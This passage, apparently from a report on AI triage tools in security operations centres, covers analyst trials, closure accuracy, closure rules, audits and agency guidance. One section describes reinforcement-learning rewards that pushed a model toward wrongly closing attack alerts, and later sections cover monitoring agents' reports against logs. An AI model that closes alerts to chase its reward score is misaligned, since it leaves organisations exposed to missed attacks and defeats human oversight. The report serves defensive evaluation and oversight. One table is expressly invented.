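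Wording may matter as much as style. In Tariq and colleagues' phishing task, 98% of the model's responses pointed to specific parts of the email, so nearly all contained some explanation. The odds that people followed the advice were almost five times as high when the model gave a definite answer. Both models in the study are now old, but Canale's tests showed that newer ones can also state high confidence with little basis.

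The tool could instead select evidence and leave the verdict to the analyst. *ContextBuddy* tested something close to this with 13 participants, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system. Each participant classified four alerts with all the available data and four with only the data the tool had selected. Charts showed how the data counted for or against each type of attack. Participants classified 34 of 52 alerts correctly with all the data and 45 with the selection, and their average time fell from 187 to 142 seconds. In a third condition, they could switch between the two views and again got 34 right. That condition always came last, so tiredness may have been a factor.

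The result is promising, but the study was very small and most participants were inexperienced. The charts also suggested an answer. An analyst who sees only selected evidence depends on the tool to select the right records.

### A trial a SOC could run

None of the security experiments above separates the effect of a verdict from the effect of its reason. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* calls for experiments that compare junior and senior analysts with and without a language model, under time pressure, while varying the reasons, sources and confidence they see. A SOC can run a smaller version on its own past alerts, with four conditions that all give analysts their usual search tools.

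| Condition | What the tool adds |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Evidence only | The records it collected, without a verdict or a reason |
| Verdict only | "Close" or "escalate" |
| Verdict with reason | The verdict and its written reason |

Comparing the last two conditions shows the effect of the reason. Comparing "verdict only" with "no AI" shows the effect of the verdict, and comparing "evidence only" with "no AI" shows whether the tool's choice of records helps.

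The SOC needs four queues of similar difficulty, made up of alerts whose true cause it has confirmed. Each might hold 50 alerts, ten from attacks and 40 harmless. The tool should be wrong about six of the 50, closing four attack alerts and escalating two harmless ones. The best source for these errors is the tool's own past mistakes, because they come with the reasons and records it produced at the time. If there are too few, the SOC can plant errors as Bono did. The same alerts should appear in the "no AI" condition to measure how hard they are to judge without help.

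With 12 analysts, the SOC can form four groups of three. Every analyst works through all four queues, one per session. The groups work under the conditions in different orders and on different queues, so neither practice nor an easy queue favours one condition. Analysts should know how often the tool is wrong, but not on which alerts. They give a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each alert, and the software records the time. The SOC shouldn't use the results to assess individuals, or people will work more carefully than they normally do.

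Each condition then yields 48 judgements of wrongly closed attack alerts and 456 of correctly closed harmless ones. These results are invented:

| Condition | Attack alerts caught after a wrong closure | Harmless alerts closed after a correct closure | Minutes per alert | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 38 of 48 | 310 of 456 | 2.3 | 58 |
| Evidence only | 39 of 48 | 365 of 456 | 1.7 | 61 |
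| Verdict only | 29 of 48 | 388 of 456 | 1.8 | 70 |
| Verdict with reason | 22 of 48 | 402 of 456 | 1.6 | 83 |

Here analysts work fastest and raise the fewest false alarms when the tool shows its verdict with a reason, and they would probably rate this format highest in a survey. But they also miss more than half of the attacks that the tool wrongly closed, and they are more confident when they are wrong. Showing only the evidence saves nearly as much time without this loss in detection, so the SOC should prefer it for any alert where a missed attack would be expensive.

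The gap between 29 and 22 could easily be chance, so these results wouldn't prove that the reason made things worse. About 40 judgements per condition are enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Microsoft's trial, but detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes nearly 400. Several judgements by one analyst also provide less information than the same number from different people. Few SOCs could detect a 10-point effect alone, but several that use the same product could follow one protocol and combine their results.

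## Set closure rules and audit closed alerts

Wrong closures rarely come to light on their own, so a SOC has to decide in advance which alerts a tool may close, and then search the closed alerts for missed attacks. A vendor's claim that "99.9% of closures were correct" can't replace either step, because a tool can reach that figure while missing every attack.

### Closure accuracy and missed attacks

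Suppose a tool triages 100,000 alerts, of which 100 belong to attacks.

| | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 40 | 99,000 | 99,040 |
| Escalated | 60 | 900 | 960 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The negative predictive value is the share of closed alerts that were harmless. In the top row, this is 99,000 / 99,040, or 99.96%. The false-negative rate is the share of attack alerts that the tool closed. In the first column, this is 40 / 100, or 40%.

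If 0.1% of alerts are attacks, a tool that closed every alert without analyzing it would still have a negative predictive value of 99.9%. A vendor who quotes this measure should therefore also give the share of attacks among the alerts and the false-negative rate.

The false-negative rate is much harder to measure, because the SOC learns about the 40 only if someone reviews the closed alerts.

Both measures count alerts, so the SOC should also report how many attacks it missed entirely. The number could be zero, if each of the 40 closed alerts came from an attack that also raised an escalated alert, or as high as 40.

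### When closing an alert pays

A SOC can use costs to set its threshold for closing alerts, just as it can for escalating them. If a missed attack costs as much as 1,000 reviews, closing an alert saves money on average only when the chance that it is part of an attack is below about 1 in 1,000.

This limit assumes that a review always catches the attack. If reviewers catch 80% of attacks, each review prevents less damage on average and the limit rises to 0.125%. The cost ratio affects the limit far more than the catch rate does. At five minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 83 hours, which costs much less than most ransomware attacks, so many SOCs should probably use a higher ratio and a lower limit.

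By this test, the closures in the table are worthwhile overall. About 0.04% of them were attacks, so the tool saved 99,040 reviews, and the attacks it missed cost as much as 40,000 reviews. A SOC could reasonably accept a false-negative rate of 40% if those were its costs and it had no better way to use the tool.

But a low average can include a group of alerts that the tool shouldn't close. Suppose all 40 wrong closures were among 2,000 closed alerts about sign-ins from new countries. The chance of an attack in that group is 2%, which is 20 times the limit. Sending the group to analysts would take 2,000 reviews and prevent losses equivalent to up to 40,000 reviews. The SOC should therefore apply the limit to each kind of alert separately. It can use the tool's probabilities for this only if they are calibrated at such low values. Otherwise, it needs error rates from audits.

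### How training can encourage closure

A developer who trains a model with rewards also sets a closure threshold, perhaps without noticing. Canale trained the small open model further with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These were the scores for closing an alert or sending it to review:

| | Harmless alert | Attack alert |
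|---|---|---|
| Close | +1 | −1 |
| Send to review | 0 | +0.5 |

If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it scores (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average, and reviewing it scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%, which is 400 times the 0.1% limit in the cost example. To lower the threshold to 0.1%, the score for closing an attack would have to be about −1,000.

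Canale ran this training on the small model after it had learned from labelled examples. Before the training, the model's wrong-closure rate was 36% for unseen attack types and 11% for familiar ones. All six runs raised both rates, and the rate for familiar types rose to between 14% and 34%.

The rewards may explain these results, but the evidence is mixed. In two of the six runs, Canale made the penalty for closing an attack five times as large, which should have lowered the threshold to about 15%. Compared with otherwise identical runs, wrong closures of unseen types fell from 57% to 43% in one case and rose from 68% to 70% in the other. The training method may have weakened the effect of the larger penalty. It compared eight answers to each alert and rescaled the differences between their scores, so the size of the penalty cancelled out when every answer was either a closure or a review.

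The unseen types were also less varied than they might sound, since 56 of the 83 alerts concerned people using emergency access when there was no emergency. When the training data included every attack type, reinforcement learning lowered wrong closures from 27% to 16%, though Canale tried this only once.

A second round of training on labelled examples worked better than any of the six runs. The model then wrongly closed 13% of the unseen attack alerts while still closing 89% of the false alarms. Buyers should ask how the vendor scored wrong closures during training, but test results on unseen attacks are better evidence than the vendor's answer.

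### Rules that limit what a tool may close

A SOC can enforce closure rules with an ordinary program, so that the model's verdict alone is never enough to close an alert. The table applies four such rules to the accountant's sign-in from Lisbon.

| Rule | What it requires for the Lisbon alert | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Positive evidence of a harmless cause | A booking in the company's travel system | Many harmless alerts leave no such record |
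| A minimum set of completed searches | Working searches for forwarding rules, new phones and other sign-ins | The attack may have left traces elsewhere |
| A cap by severity | Review by a person if the alert is rated high | A serious attack may raise only low-rated alerts |
| A policy that decides before the model | Review by a person, without asking the model, if the risk score is 0.9 or more | It depends on the score and on the cut-off |

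Positive evidence and completed searches work best together. A booking explains why the accountant might be in Lisbon, but someone could still have stolen her password during the trip. A search that finds no forwarding rule makes a break-in less likely but doesn't explain the sign-in. AIDA, the triage system built by Tsegai and colleagues, accepts either as grounds for closure, but a SOC could require both for accounts that can approve payments.

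A search should count as complete only if the logs cover the whole period, so the program should keep the alert open until any late logs have arrived. The delay is acceptable because closing the alert is not urgent.

A severity cap is the easiest rule to write because it needs no probabilities. A cap based on the importance of the account or machine covers some of the serious attacks that raise only low-rated alerts.

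A SOC can also let the tool close only the kinds of alert in which it has missed no threats in the past. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this on four kinds of alert from a large company's SOC. Its system writes instructions for a triage agent and revises them after mistakes. It accepts a version only if the agent escalates every threat in a set of 100 past alerts, then picks the most accurate of the accepted versions. If no version passes, people triage all alerts of that kind.

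The system found a version that passed for all four kinds of alert. In one set, the agent escalated all eight threats and closed about 83 of the 92 harmless alerts. On 150 later alerts of each kind, it caught every threat for three kinds but only 80.7% for the fourth, so it would have closed almost one in five threats of that kind.

This evidence is useful because the alerts came from a working SOC and the test alerts all came later. But eight threats are too few for a perfect score to mean much. A tool that closed 30% of threats would still catch all eight about 6% of the time, even on fresh alerts, and this system had revised its instructions on the same alerts. The labels were also the analysts' decisions, so if analysts had wrongly closed an attack, the system would have learned to close it too.

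### Canale's complete pipeline

Canale tested a policy that limits the model in advance, using a complete pipeline for the simulated company. A few rare and severe signals, such as a program reading stored credentials, go straight to analysts. The pipeline combines other signals into risk scores and sends any alert with a score of 0.9 or more to analysts without using the model. Gemini 4 judges the rest, but it can close an alert only with a benign verdict and a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

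| | First three simulated periods | Three fresh periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 127 of 209 | 128 of 216 |
| Sent to analysts whatever the model said | 102 | 105 |
| Left to the model | 25 | 23 |
| Lost because the model closed every alert | 0 | 4 |

Canale generated the fresh periods after settling the design, so they are the fairer test. In those periods, the model lost about 17% of the attacks left to it, but only 3% of all the attacks the pipeline had detected, because the policy kept the model from deciding on most attacks. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day in the first periods and from 20.0 to 5.8 in the fresh ones.

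The zero in the first test was partly due to luck and to the number of alerts per attack. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained events from attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The simulated company produces many alerts for each attack because the pipeline spreads risk between connected accounts and devices. A SOC where an attack usually raises only one alert would have less protection.

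Most of the improvement over simpler pipelines came from scoring alerts better before the model judged them. In one simulated period, 37% of attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 judged alerts from a simpler scoring system, and 67% did when it judged alerts from the better one, with the same number of false alarms. The limits on closure helped less. When Canale removed them and let the model judge every alert, it lost four of the 127 attacks.

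Checking the risk score before calling the model, instead of afterwards, saved 19% of the calls. It changed no decisions, because the model could never close a high-risk alert.

The choice of model still matters for the attacks that the policy leaves the model to judge. When a small model trained on labelled examples replaced Gemini 4 in the first test, it missed 15 of the 25 attacks because its confidence was always 0.9, which satisfied the confidence rule. After the second round of training, the same kind of model missed none, but it let through 10.2 false alarms a day.

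The pipeline never detected the other 82 attacks in the first test, so no closure rule could have helped catch them. A SOC that audits only closed alerts will also miss attacks like these.

### How to audit closed alerts

An audit should combine several methods:

1. Take a random sample of everything the tools closed, including alerts that a filter suppressed before they reached the queue. Wait a few days before reviewing them, so that late logs and outside reports have time to arrive.
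2. Hide the tool's verdict and reason from the reviewers, because analysts tend to accept a benign verdict. Mix in some escalated alerts, or reviewers will know that the tool closed every alert in front of them.
3. Take extra samples from risky groups. These include closures after empty searches, closures that rely on attacker-controlled fields, new kinds of alert, and the first closures after a model update.
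4. Plant attacks. Testers carry out safe imitations of real attacks on the live network, and the SOC counts how many it loses because the tool closed all their alerts.
5. Reopen closed alerts when new evidence contradicts the grounds for closing them.

Reviewers also need a "can't tell" option. If they use it often for one kind of alert, the SOC is probably not collecting enough evidence for a tool to close those alerts.

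Planting attacks is the most direct way to measure how many the tool misses, because the SOC knows how many there were. If testers plant 50 and the tool misses none, the SOC can be 95% confident that its miss rate for similar attacks is below about 6%. The result applies only to similar attacks, which is a serious limitation because real attackers may do something the testers didn't think of.

A SOC can catch sudden changes by repeating simulated attacks, which takes little effort. Canale generated a new simulated period and compared each detection measure with its usual range. A measure would fail if it was more than three standard deviations worse than its average. A SOC could run this check nightly and before each update.

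### How many closed alerts to review

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen closures and find no errors. If a share q of all closures were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰, or about 5% when q is 1%. The SOC can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its closures are wrong, which still allows for up to about 100 wrong closures in every 10,000.

There is a convenient shortcut for samples without errors, which is to divide 3 by the sample size.

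| Closures reviewed, no errors found | Upper bound on wrong closures | Wrong closures this allows per 10,000 | Hours of work at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 83 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 |

One wrong closure among 300 reviewed alerts raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. The bounds also assume that reviewers recognise every wrong closure. If they caught only 83%, as the control group did in Microsoft's phishing trial, the upper bound for 300 reviews with no errors found would be about 1.2%.

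Even a large random sample can miss the problem in the example at the start of this section. Only 0.04% of that tool's closures were wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 89% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 would contain none about 30% of the time. Finding no errors in a sample of 3,000 would still be consistent with 99 wrong closures among the 99,040. Since the tool escalated 60 attack alerts, its false-negative rate could then be as high as 62%.

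Extra sampling of risky groups can make wrong closures much easier to find. If all 40 wrong closures are among the 2,000 closed alerts about sign-ins from new countries, a sample of 300 from that group will contain six on average and almost certainly at least one. Six errors in 300 would suggest about 40 in the whole group. The SOC should report this rate separately, because adding the extra reviews to the random sample would overstate the tool's overall error rate.

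The SOC still needs the random sample because it is guessing which groups are risky. If it sampled only those groups, the audit would not reveal any risky group the SOC had overlooked.

### What to do after a wrong closure

Chen and colleagues' system writes new instructions as soon as a sampled check finds one missed threat, or when overall accuracy falls significantly. It then learns from the latest alerts and discards the old ones, because the right verdict can change. For instance, an alert about a malicious address may no longer need human review once the company's firewall blocks that address.

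This keeps the instructions up to date, but 100 recent alerts may not include a rare attack that the tool used to catch. A SOC that uses this approach should keep a permanent set of older attacks and test every new version on them.

Retraining after each error may also be too drastic for a large SOC. At the error rate in the example, a review of 3,000 closures would find at least one error about 70% of the time. It makes more sense to stop automatic closure for the affected kind of alert, find every closure that relied on the same grounds, and restart automatic closure once the cause is clear.

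After CrowdStrike reported the 3CX attack, for example, a SOC that had recorded why it closed each alert could have searched for every alert about the app that it had closed because of the valid signature or the clean VirusTotal result. It could then have reopened those alerts and removed any exceptions. If it had recorded only "false positive", it would have had to start again from the raw logs.

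### The closure record

The record should let an auditor repeat the decision and see its gaps. The following example for the Lisbon alert assumes that the SOC requires a travel booking and three completed searches.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Alert | Sign-in to the accountant's email account from a new country, Tuesday 1 December 2026, 07:12; risk score 0.40 |
| Verdict | Benign, business travel; closed at 08:45 |
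| Evidence links | Flight booking in the company's travel system, which her email account can't edit; sign-in record showing her usual laptop's identifier, which an attacker could copy |
| Completed searches | Forwarding rules created between 07:00 and 07:40, none found; phones registered in the same period, none found; sign-ins from other countries in the past 24 hours, none found |
| Failed searches | First search for forwarding rules, at 07:32, because email logs were an hour late; repeated successfully at 08:42 |
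| Model version | Name and exact version of the model, version 12 of its instructions, link to the saved input and query results |
| Policy applied | Travel rule, version 4: booking from a protected source, three completed searches, risk score below 0.9 |
| Not checked | File-sharing logs; forwarding rules created after 07:40; whether the accountant herself signed in |
| Reopen if | The travel system shows a cancellation, a forwarding rule appears within seven days, or she reports the laptop missing |
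| Person responsible | Head of the identity team, who approved the travel rule |

The model should write only the verdict and its reason. An ordinary program should fill in the searches, failures, versions and policy from its own logs. The program can also identify sources that weren't checked by comparing the searches with a list of all relevant sources for that kind of alert.

The "not checked" field is useful only if someone acts on it. In this example, an attacker could have created a forwarding rule at 07:45, just outside the period searched. The conditions for reopening therefore require the program to repeat the search for the next seven days.

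The SOC should store these records where neither the triage agent nor an intruder can edit them. A later correction should be a new entry, so an auditor can still see what information the tool had when it closed the alert.

### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant official advice is *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, which government cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote together (NCSC-NZ). The version that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published on 27 May advises organisations to test AI tools in their own environment before using them, and warns that vendor claims and demonstrations aren't enough. It says tests should include noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, and that organisations should keep monitoring the tool afterwards in case its accuracy changes.

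The guidance's questions for vendors include a request to demonstrate how the product logs its inputs, decisions and outputs, and how an investigator can reconstruct them after an incident. A vendor could answer this well by showing a completed closure record for a real alert. Other questions cover how the vendor prevents automation bias and who is accountable when the AI makes a mistake. According to the guidance, accountability should stay with the human defender, so a SOC needs a named person accountable for each closure rule.

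Separate advice covers AI agents in general. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published jointly by the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and other agencies, tells operators to monitor an agent's tool calls, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, according to TechInformed. It also tells them to use several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with system logs. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government agencies for auditable reasoning logs, which would also need to be compared with system logs.

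Whether an agent may close alerts without approval is a separate question. The Australian Signals Directorate wants a person to approve actions that are "high impact or state-changing", and limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Anyone can reopen a ticket, but that doesn't undo what an attacker did in the meantime. Closure is therefore reversible in a useful sense only if audits or new evidence get wrongly closed alerts reopened soon enough to limit the damage.

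The guidance also describes a SOC that gradually gains confidence in its platform's ability to suppress false positives, but it doesn't specify what should justify that confidence. It sets no acceptable rate of missed attacks and no sample size for audits. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports later advice from the directorate that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. A SOC can turn this into a rule by first letting the platform close one common, low-risk kind of alert, and adding another only after a set number of blind reviews and planted attacks. It would withdraw permission if the error rate passed a limit it had set based on its costs.
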